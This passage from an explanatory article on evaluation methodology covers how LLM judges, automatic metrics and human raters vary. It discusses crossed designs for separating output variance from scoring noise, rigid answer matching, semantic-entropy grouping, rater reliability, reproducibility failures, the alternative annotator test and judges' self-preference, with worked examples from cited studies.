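Adding rules may not be a neutral change either. Lawyers have a principle, the whole-text canon, that a reader should interpret each part of a text in light of the rest. The 57 rules include "Be concise and conversational" and "Be thorough but efficient". A long answer may break the first rule taken alone, but a judge given both rules may reasonably accept it. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules like these. The study has no gold labels, so it can't show whether the separate or joint verdicts were more often right.

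That defence is weaker for rules about safety. In another exchange, a passenger who feels "a bit buzzed" asks whether to take over from a drunker driver, and the model says yes. The judge GPT-OSS-120B found a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, but when given all the rules it dismissed that one in two short sentences without appealing to any other. This looks more like a hasty reading than a careful balancing of rules. Liao and colleagues also tried stating which rules override which. This reduced the inconsistency for three judges, increased it for two and made no significant difference for one.

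Requiring a verdict on every rule had similarly mixed effects. Training worked better. When the researchers trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to make its overall verdicts match its separate ones, inconsistency on new exchanges fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. They note that they could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the overall ones, so the judge became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Rewriting the rules to include explicit priorities and exceptions also helped. With two revised sets of rules, 18% and 21% of the exchanges went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4% became inconsistent.

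A team can cause this effect by accident when it adds criteria to its judge's prompt. Suppose that in March the team asked the judge only whether each summary contained unsupported claims, and the judge flagged 60 of 500 summaries. In April, the team added nine criteria on style and structure, and the judge flagged 35 of 500 new summaries for unsupported claims. Before concluding that the system became more accurate, the team should run the April prompt on the March summaries. If the judge flags about 35 of those too, the longer prompt is enough to explain the drop.

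## Telling unstable meaning from unstable scoring

The tests so far keep the text fixed. When a system writes new text and the score changes, a team that scores each output only once can't tell whether the text or the scoring caused the change. It can tell by generating several outputs for each prompt and scoring each output several times.

### Several outputs, each scored several times

Statisticians call this a crossed design if the same scoring runs cover every output. Suppose a system writes five summaries of one article, and a judge scores each of them out of 10 in five runs:

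| Summary | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 4, 6, 8, 6 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5, 8, 8, 6, 8 | 7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 9, 6, 8, 6, 6 | 7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 7, 7, 9, 5, 7 | 7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6, 9, 9, 7, 9 | 8 | 2.0 |

Summary 5 looks two points better than summary 1. But an average of five noisy scores is still noisy, so the means would differ somewhat even if the five summaries were identical. The expected variance of the means is

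$$\text{variance of output means} = \sigma^2_{\text{output}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scoring}}}{K}$$

where σ²_output is the true variance between outputs, σ²_scoring is the variance of repeated scores of one output, and K is the number of scores per output. Here the scoring variance is 2.0 and the five means have a variance of 0.50, so the true variance between outputs is 0.50 − 2.0/5 = 0.10. A single score has a variance of 0.10 + 2.0 = 2.1, and about 95% of that (2.0/2.1) is scoring noise.

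With only five outputs, 0.10 is a very rough estimate. If the summaries were all equally good, normally distributed noise would spread the means at least this widely about a third of the time. Adding prompts makes the estimate more precise. The team calculates the variance of the output means for each prompt and averages the results. If 50 articles with five summaries each gave the same two variances, noise alone would produce a spread at least this wide only about 2% of the time.

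The subtraction can also give a negative number. If the means had a variance of 0.30, the result would be −0.10. Researchers usually record this as zero, which means only that they found no difference between the outputs with this design. The outputs may still differ in quality.

The calculation has to keep prompts separate because some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the system writes. Pooling all the scores would confuse differences between prompts with differences between outputs. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 74% of the variance in a judge's scores lay between prompts and 26% between answers to the same prompt. Yagubyan found that 55.3% of the variance in pointwise scores lay between questions and the other 44.7% was noise.

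Suppose the team whose average fell from 7.4 to 6.7 summarized the same 500 articles both times and scored each summary once. Rewriting and rescoring have a combined variance of 2.1 per score, so the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of √(2 × 2.1/500), or 0.092. The fall is more than seven times the standard error, so random variation can't explain it. Either the system or the judge has changed systematically. To find out which, the team can mix the old and new summaries and have one judge score them all again.

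*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design with five judges instead of five runs of one judge. On MT-Bench, five models answered each of 80 questions ten times. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, they held five conversations in each of 50 scenarios. The table shows how much of the variance lay between answers to the same question and how much remained after accounting for questions, answers and each judge's average strictness.

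| Model | MT-Bench, between answers | MT-Bench, left over | MindEval, between answers | MindEval, left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.266 | 1.486 | 0.100 | 0.159 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 1.130 | 0.019 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.564 | 0.047 | 0.207 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0.661 | 0.016 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.830 | 0.002 | 0.061 |

The two zeros are negative estimates that Zhu and colleagues set to zero. They conclude that stronger models write more consistent answers, which may be true, but their method probably underestimates the variance between answers. Each judge scored an answer only once, so the leftover variance includes judges' reactions to particular questions as well as noise. If one judge marks a certain question harshly, the leftover variance rises, but the average scores of all ten answers fall by the same amount, so the variance between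 answers doesn't change. Subtracting all the leftover variance therefore removes too much. Having each judge score every answer twice would show how much of the leftover variance is noise.

A team can also vary the system's prompt and the judge's prompt separately. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did this with explanations written by GPT-5.2. When the researchers told the model to stay grounded and hedge when uncertain, the share of explanations that the judge found faulty fell by only 4 percentage points.

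Even a precise estimate of the variance between outputs doesn't show that their meaning varies. ROUGE has no scoring noise, so all of its variance lies between outputs. Yet two outputs that mean the same thing can have very different ROUGE scores, as in the committee example. The variance of 0.10 between the five summaries could also come from a judge that gives longer sentences higher scores. To find out whether meaning varies, the team has to compare the meanings of the outputs, using either people or an automatic check it has tested.

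### Rigid answer matching

Several studies had found that small changes to a prompt's wording could greatly change a model's accuracy. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, investigated how much of this effect came from the scoring. They tested four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they used 12 prompt templates, which asked the same questions but varied in features such as the instructions and the answer labels.

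The researchers compared conventional scoring with an LLM judge. For three sets of multiple-choice science questions, the conventional software checked which option the model gave the highest probability. For NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, it counted shared words, so "Fifty years" scored 0.5 against "50 years". For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and assessed whether the response matched the correct answer. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no conventional method, so only the judge scored it.

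The largest change was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, one of the science sets. Under conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, it averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, fell by a factor of about 3,000. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge's figures, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation.)

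The model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of templates. The three multiple-choice rows cover only the four open models.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |
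| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. The MATH results are good evidence for this because the scoring software recognizes equivalent answers and was as stable as the judge. The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because the conventional software scored probabilities, while the judge scored a written answer. One template specified the form "I have chosen option [choice]", and a model that is about to write "I" may give the letter B a low probability even if it would go on to choose B. These results show that scoring by probability is fragile, but not that strict scoring of the written answers would have been. On NarrativeQA, both methods scored the same text, and the judge still produced more stable rankings.

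Matching rules can also affect other findings. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), AI agents that behaved more consistently were usually more accurate. On hard questions this relationship reversed for three of the four models, but the reversal disappeared when the researchers replaced their fuzzy matching rule with one based on word overlap.

The main objection to Hua and colleagues' conclusion is that a lenient judge can hide real differences. A judge that accepted every answer would report 100% accuracy for every template and no sensitivity at all. More generally, if a judge accepts a share L of wrong answers, a true accuracy of a appears as

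$$a_{\text{observed}} = L + (1-L)\,a$$

and every difference between templates shrinks by a factor of 1 − L. If L is 0.5, accuracies of 80% and 70% appear as 90% and 85%.

Lenient judges are common. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that four of five judges gave higher scores than human experts. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use tasks, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. Accurate judges can also be lenient. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs that averaged 96.5% accuracy. On items where the judges came close to agreeing, the leniency rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 and two other models to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

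But a judge that was equally lenient for every template can't explain the result for Gemma-2. To shrink the standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.005, it would have had to accept 98% of wrong answers. Gemma-2's accuracy would then have been at least 98%, but it was 90%.

Hua and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with human ones. Three annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. Cohen's kappa between the annotators' majority verdict and the judge's was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, so the objection is stronger there.

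The study gives good evidence against large swings in average accuracy, but the annotators' verdicts also show that individual answers changed between correct and wrong. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either correct under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence of stability. On the other 27%, correctness changed at least once. That share was 48% for GPQA Diamond and 14% for ARC-Challenge. Gemma-2's overall accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely moved, so the gains and losses must have mostly cancelled out.

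Correctness scores also miss some changes in meaning. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) cites an earlier objection that the variance of accuracy can't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

An earlier dispute about strict scoring concerned abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed many of these jumps to the choice of metric. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right independently with probability p, it passes an exact-match test with probability p⁵. As p rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 8% to 33% to 77%. Quanta Magazine reports that under other metrics, digit accuracy rose steadily with model size.

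Later work found jumps in performance that a change of metric does not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared them by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. A Chinese exam benchmark and two sets of mathematics problems had a similar threshold. For the two exam benchmarks, they also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct answer. This probability can change gradually, but it too began to improve only at the threshold.

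Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained models of the same size from different random starting points and found that some learned a task well while others barely learned it. As models grow, the share that succeed can rise gradually, but someone who trains only one model of each size may see a sudden jump. This also happened with continuous measures of loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

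Multiple-choice scores can also jump because the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options change, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it gives each of three wrong options 0.2, it answers correctly. If it gives one of them 0.5, it answers incorrectly, although its probability for the correct option is the same.

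All-or-nothing scoring can also exaggerate an ordinary change between two versions of a system. If an answer counts only when all five of its facts are right, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% per fact lowers the score from 77% to 59%. The outputs did get worse, but scoring both versions fact by fact would show a drop of five points instead of 18.

### Grouping outputs by meaning

A team can check whether meaning has changed by sorting the outputs for each prompt into groups with the same meaning. The usual method comes from research on semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes sampling several answers to a question, grouping them by meaning and calculating how widely they are spread over the groups.

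The grouping relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. A language model or a smaller network trained to recognize entailment takes the answers one at a time, adds each to an existing group if it matches a member, and otherwise starts a new group. In its simplest form, the entropy is

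$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model writes ten one-sentence answers to a question about the committee's decision. Six say in various words that it rejected the plan, three say that it accepted the plan, and one says that it has not voted. The entropy is 0.90. If all ten gave the same decision, it would be 0, however much their wording differed.

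Mutual entailment is often too strict. "The committee rejected the plan on Tuesday" entails "The committee rejected the plan", but not the other way round, so the method puts them in different groups. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example of two descriptions of mammals that failed the test because one added "like humans and dogs". Whether such a detail matters depends on the question. The day matters if the user asked when the committee decided, but not if they asked what it decided.

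Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured these errors on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. An entailment model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers when one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Embeddings erred in the other direction, giving an average of 0.91 to pairs in which the researchers had changed the key fact, so a team that relied on them could miss a real contradiction. Hoche and colleagues trained a new model to compare answers in light of the question, and methods that used it detected unreliable answers better in 120 of 126 tests.

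On another set of questions, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings of outputs with a person's, and the two agreed on about 80–90% of pairs. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, so a team could expect five to nine errors per prompt.

A team can correct for such errors if it first tests the check on pairs that people have labelled. If the check separates a share s of pairs that mean the same and merges a share m of pairs that differ, the true share of differing pairs is

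$$d = \frac{o - s}{1 - s - m}$$

where o is the share that the check reports as different. Suppose s is 10%, m is 5% and the check reports that 18% of pairs differ. The corrected figure is 0.08/0.85, or about 9%. Without the correction, the team would have reported twice as much change in meaning as there was. The labelled pairs should resemble the team's own outputs and include paraphrases, answers of different lengths and answers with one changed fact.

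Some outputs can be compared more directly. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) compares programs by running them on the same fixed inputs, without an LLM judge or a text matcher.

### Evidence that outputs change in meaning

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks discarded any that seemed to change the meaning. Five people examined about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the checks on 92–98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The models answered every version at temperature 0. On factual questions, four LLM judges labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and at least three had to agree. On mathematics questions, software compared the numbers.

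The researchers then compared each model's result for the original wording with its most common result across all the wordings. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two differ.

| Model | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Mismatch rate | Questions with more than one result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.0 | 23.1% | 39.2% |
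| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA (short facts) | +0.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 0.0 | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |

For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, average accuracy did not change, but nearly a quarter of the questions had a different result. Rigid matching probably doesn't explain this, because the judges could accept different phrasings and the software treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer.

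The last column overstates the instability because it counts a question if even one of its labels differs. If a question has nine versions and each label has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, labelling errors alone would produce a differing label on 17% of questions. Labelling errors affect the mismatch rate less because one wrong label among the paraphrases seldom changes the majority.

Some of the mismatches come from faulty paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Qwen3 0.6B, it rose from 17.7% to 18.8%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore account for a third to a half of the strong models' mismatches on this benchmark, but they don't explain the weak model's much higher rate.

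These results fit the human verdicts that Hua and colleagues collected. In their sample, the correctness of GPT-4.1-mini's answers changed on 12% of SimpleQA questions. Faghih and colleagues used three labels instead of two and reworded the questions themselves, and they found more than one result on 18% of questions. Both studies found stable averages and many changed answers, and they differ mainly in which they emphasize.

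Meaning can also change when the prompt stays the same. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight recent models the same 100 records of customer feedback and asked for the main themes, such as the top three customer problems. Each model answered each of three questions ten times. The researchers measured the change between two runs as

$$\text{theme churn} = 1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

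where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two runs and M is the number that match. If each run lists five themes and two of them match, the churn is 0.6. The averages ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Some of this churn comes from how themes are matched. Two themes matched if their names had a similarity of at least 0.82. In a second experiment with Claude Fable 5, churn was 0.55 at that threshold, 0.36 at 0.76, and 0.81 at 0.90, so the same answers can look fairly stable or very unstable depending on the threshold. Bagal and colleagues point out that their own system, which looks up stored categories, had much lower churn at every threshold. But that system repeats its category names almost word for word, so the comparison doesn't show how well the matching handles paraphrases.

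The counts are better evidence of a change in meaning. Each answer had to state how many records mentioned each theme, and even for matching themes the models' counts differed by an average of 8–25% between runs. Reporting that 40 customers complained about billing is a different claim from reporting that 30 did. Some of the matched themes may be slightly different categories, but in that case the report still changed.

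Other studies of repeated prompts found more stability. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered each question 20 times, and the most common answer appeared in at least 90% of the runs for 85% of model-question pairs. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) checked ten answers to each of 270 prompts for entailment and classed 90% to 97% of the prompts as consistently answered, depending on the model.

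Two answers can differ in meaning and still both get high quality scores. When researchers asked Claude 4.7 whether HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections, makes a site safe, one answer was that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and domain validation, and another was that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 for quality.

### Patterns and what they support

The table assumes that the team used the same prompts throughout and had one judge score the old and new outputs together.

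| Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Output means differ no more than scoring noise would make them | The scores give no evidence that the outputs differ, although their meanings still might |
| Output means differ by more than noise, but people find the same meaning | The metric is reacting to wording, length or format |
| Output means differ by more than noise, and people find different meanings | The outputs changed, and people still have to decide which are better |
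| Scores are equal, but the outputs contradict each other | The metric is missing a change in meaning |
| Accuracy varies across prompts with strict matching, but not with a check that people have confirmed | Rigid matching caused most of the variation in accuracy |
| Accuracy is stable with an LLM judge, but people reject many answers that it accepts | A lenient judge may be hiding real differences |
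| Average accuracy is stable, but many individual answers switch between correct and incorrect | The answers are unstable, and gains and losses cancel out |
| An all-or-nothing score jumps, but a score with partial credit moves slightly | The outputs changed a little, and the metric exaggerated it |
| An automatic check reports many changes in meaning, but the number depends heavily on its threshold | The amount of change is unknown until people label a sample |

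## Checking the metric against human judgement

A judge's scores can stay stable when the team repeats a run, reorders the answers or rewords the prompt, and still favour summaries that careful readers would reject. To check for this, the team has to compare the judge's scores with human ratings. Human ratings also contain noise and bias, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the judge is wrong.

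### Collecting human ratings

Suppose the team draws 100 of its 500 summaries at random for people to rate, to check whether it can trust its judge's scores. The sample should cover the normal range of quality, because a narrow sample makes any metric look worse. If the summaries' true quality has a variance of 0.6 and the raters' noise has a variance of 0.4, then 60% of the variation in the ratings reflects real differences. In a sample of very similar summaries, the true variance might be only 0.2. With the same rater noise, only a third of the variation (0.2/0.6) would then reflect real differences. Choosing only the best and worst summaries makes the metric look better than it is.

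At least three people then rate every sampled summary without seeing the judge's scores, each other's ratings or the name of the system that wrote it. They need the same criteria as the judge, because if people rate overall quality and the judge rates coherence, the two may disagree without either being wrong.

The team should compare the raters with each other before comparing them with the judge. If the raters' errors are independent and similar in size, the correlation between two raters estimates the reliability of a single rating. For verdicts such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the team can use kappa. When agreement is low, it helps to read the summaries the raters disagreed on. One person may be marking down every missing detail while another ignores them, and clearer instructions would fix that with less work than collecting extra ratings.

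The right statistic depends on how the team uses the scores. A team that ranks systems needs a rank correlation across systems, while a team that filters individual summaries needs the correlation across summaries, or kappa if the judge only passes or fails them. A team that reports the score itself, such as 7.4 out of 10, also needs the mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between the judge's scores and people's) and the bias (the average gap with its sign). The error can be small even if the judge can't tell summaries apart, as when it gives every summary the average human score. Raw agreement and kappa should cover the same items, since a mismatch probably explains the low kappas in *Reliability without Validity*.

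The result also needs a confidence interval. With 100 summaries, an observed correlation of 0.52 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.65, and with 50 summaries it widens to 0.28 to 0.70. Bootstrapping is a common way to compute the interval and works for any of these statistics. If the sample has several summaries of each article, the team should resample whole articles, because treating related summaries as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

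### How noise hides a true relation

Random error on either side lowers the correlation between a metric and people. Write the metric's score as M = T_M + E_M and the human rating as H = T_H + E_H, where each T is the stable part of the measurement and each E is random error. If the errors are independent of each other and of the stable parts, they add to the variance of M and H but not to their covariance, which measures how the two vary together. Reliability, R, is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from its stable part. The observed correlation is therefore

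$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\text{cov}(T_M, T_H)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(M)\,\text{var}(H)}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_M \times R_H}$$

If the true correlation is 0.8, the metric's reliability is 0.7 and the human ratings' reliability is 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.52. Very different combinations of true correlation and reliability can produce the same observed correlation.

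| Main problem | True correlation | Metric reliability | Human reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on both sides | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Noisy human ratings | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| A poor metric | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

More human ratings would help a great deal if the noise is mainly in those ratings, but hardly at all if the problem is a poor metric. In the example with noise on both sides, averaging three people's ratings cuts the human noise variance from 0.4 to 0.13 and raises the reliability from 0.60 to 0.82. The observed correlation rises to 0.61, though the metric is the same. Two papers could therefore report 0.52 and 0.61 for the same metric because one used more raters.

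Dividing the observed correlation by √(R_M × R_H), where R_M and R_H are the reliabilities of the metric and the human judgements, estimates the true correlation. The division also widens the confidence interval. With 100 summaries, an interval of 0.36 to 0.65 becomes 0.56 to 1.00, before allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities. If the team underestimates a reliability, the corrected figure can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. It's safest to report the raw and corrected figures together.

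The correction removes only random error. If the judge and the raters both favour long summaries, that shared preference is part of T_M and T_H and may raise the "true" correlation.

### A consistent judge that disagrees with people

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured how well model judges agreed with themselves and with people on the same answers. A small GPT-2 model answered 100 questions on topics from arithmetic to writing, three times each. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100. The judges were two open models that can run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and they scored every answer three times using fixed criteria.

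| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation per answer | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| 95% interval for that correlation | 0.145 to 0.405 | 0.178 to 0.491 |
| Spearman correlation with people | 0.258 | 0.303 |
| Mean absolute error | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Bias | +23.0 | +9.5 |

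LLaMA was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate. Its error was clearly larger, since the intervals for the two judges' errors are far apart. Its lower correlation could be due to chance, because the intervals for the correlations overlap widely. Those intervals are also probably too narrow, because Tiwari resampled individual answers rather than whole questions, and each question had three answers.

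Noise can't explain the weak correlations. The nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, and their combined score had a reliability of 0.996. The judges' scores barely changed between runs. Because both reliabilities are close to 1, correcting Qwen's correlation for noise leaves it at about 0.34. Answer length also explains little, since controlling for it changed the correlations by no more than 0.024.

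The two judges correlated at 0.53 with each other, higher than either did with people. A team that checked one judge against the other would have found moderate agreement and missed how far both were from the human scores.

These judges were small models from 2024 scoring a very weak model, and their correlation with human scores varied widely by question type, so the figures don't apply to the best current judges. The human raters also agreed unusually closely for scores out of 100, with a reliability of 0.996. That could happen if most answers were either clearly right or clearly useless, or if the raters shared a misunderstanding of the task, which the reliability figure would not reveal.

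### Human evaluations that don't repeat

Close agreement within one group of raters doesn't guarantee that another group would reach the same result. ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks, asks research groups to repeat published evaluations and compare the outcomes. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) describes a round in which the organizers chose six human evaluations from five papers and gave each to two labs. The labs could not discuss their work with each other, but the original researchers gave them detailed information that someone with only the published paper would lack. At least three of the six experiments still had problems.

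Two labs repeated an experiment in which people rated four systems' summaries of Chinese customer service conversations. The scores repeated fairly well. Belz and Thomson measure the spread with an adjusted coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples. It was between 0 and about 15 across the original and the two repeats. The order of the systems was less stable. For the fluency of summaries of the agent's side of the conversation, the original scores had a correlation of 0.995 with one lab's scores and −0.73 with the other's. Correlations across four systems are crude, and small shifts in the scores can reverse them if the systems are close together. But the original paper's finding depended on the order, and one lab could not confirm that the new method made summaries more fluent and less repetitive.

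Neither lab could repeat the original analysis exactly. Three people had rated each of the first ten conversations, and the original researchers had kept only the ratings of the "most experienced" one without explaining what experience meant. When the labs used each evaluator's ratings in turn, the ranking of the systems changed.

In another experiment, listeners compared synthetic German speech produced with a new training method to a baseline, in two speech systems. They could also say they had no preference.

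| Listeners' choice | Original | Lab 1 | Lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacotron, new method | 52.0% | 29.3% | 25.7% |
| Tacotron, baseline | 11.0% | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| FastSpeech, new method | 25.3% | 50.0% | 40.5% |
| FastSpeech, baseline | 31.3% | 12.0% | 13.1% |

The original study found a large advantage for the new method in Tacotron and none in FastSpeech, but both labs found the reverse. The first lab noticed that its results fitted the original much better if somebody had swapped the systems' names. Its 50% and 12% for FastSpeech are very close to the original 52% and 11% for Tacotron. The second lab's results did not confirm the original ones even with the names swapped. A labelling mistake could plausibly explain most of the gap.

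In an experiment on translation errors, evaluators checked passages that software had flagged as missing from a translation. They confirmed 39% of the flags in the original study, 35% in one repeat and about 22% in the other. The original analysis script had a bug, and one lab used a spreadsheet instead of the original interface. Belz and Thomson conclude that the three results are not comparable enough to interpret.

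Human evaluations can fail in similar ways to automated metrics, through undocumented choices and faulty scripts. A team can guard against these failures by keeping the individual ratings and exact instructions, and by asking new people to rate part of the sample again. The correlation between the two groups' ratings is a more cautious estimate of human reliability than agreement within one group, because it also reflects differences between groups.

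### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Even with good human ratings, a team can't decide from a correlation of 0.6 whether to replace human annotators with an LLM judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that researchers have no agreed threshold for such correlations. They propose comparing the LLM with individual annotators. The LLM can replace an annotator if it agrees with the rest of the group about as well as a human annotator does. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

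The procedure leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it measures how closely the left-out annotator agrees with the others and how closely the LLM agrees with them. Whichever is closer gets credit for the item, and both get credit for a tie. The LLM's share of credited items is ρ_LLM and the annotator's is ρ_human. A significance test then checks whether

$$\rho_{\text{LLM}} > \rho_{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$$

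where ε is a margin that allows for the LLM being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues use a larger margin for experts, whose time costs more, than for crowd-workers. After repeating this for every annotator and adjusting for the number of tests, they pass the LLM if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose three people and an LLM label 100 summaries as acceptable or unacceptable, and the margin is 0.2.

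| Annotator left out | LLM closer | Annotator closer | Tie | ρ_LLM | ρ_human | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 70 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 17 | 18 | 65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 78 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The LLM succeeds against annotators 1 and 2, so it passes. With a margin of 0.1, it would not succeed against any of the three. Because the margin can determine whether the LLM passes, the team should choose it before seeing the data.

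The number 18 appears in every row because, with three annotators and two labels, a left-out annotator can be closer than the LLM only if all three people agree and the LLM contradicts them. The LLM passes despite contradicting a unanimous verdict on 18 of 100 summaries. People are least likely to be wrong on these summaries, so the team should read them before accepting the result.

Calderon and colleagues also average ρ_LLM over the annotators, which gives the chance that the LLM is as good as or better than a randomly chosen annotator. Here the average is 0.82, but most of that comes from ties, and the human annotators' own average is 0.89.

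One study tested six LLMs as judges, using four prompting techniques on ten datasets, with annotators ranging from crowd-workers to experts. On nine of the datasets, at least one LLM passed the study's test against human annotators with at least one technique. Proprietary models such as GPT-4o did better than the open ones. Putting examples in the prompt generally helped, while asking for step-by-step reasoning or combining several outputs did not bring similar gains. Because several combinations had a chance to pass on each dataset, a team that picks one judge and one prompt in advance should expect a success rate lower than nine in ten.

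The test assumes that the annotators are a suitable standard and that the sampled items resemble those the LLM will label later. Careless annotators make the test easier to pass. If three people labelled 100 items at random, an LLM that also labelled at random would almost certainly pass with a margin of 0.2, since it would agree with them as well as they agreed with each other. The team therefore has to establish that its annotators agree with each other before running the test. Calderon and colleagues offer variants for unbalanced labels, a single expert, annotators of unequal quality and subjective tasks in which minority opinions matter.

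### Judges that prefer their own output

A judge model may favour its own text. Human ratings can reveal this bias, but swapping the order of the answers can't, because the judge would pick its own text in either position. Suppose a judge prefers its own answers to another system's 62% of the time. If people prefer those answers 60% of the time, the judge is close to fair. If people prefer them only 50% of the time, the 12-point difference may be due to the judge favouring its own text.

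The early study *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* measured self-preference partly by having a model rate summaries separately from 1 to 5. Each summary's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary of the same article 2.0, the Claude summary's normalized score was 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. A value below 0.5 means the judge rated its own summary higher. This doesn't prove bias, because GPT-4's summary might have been better.

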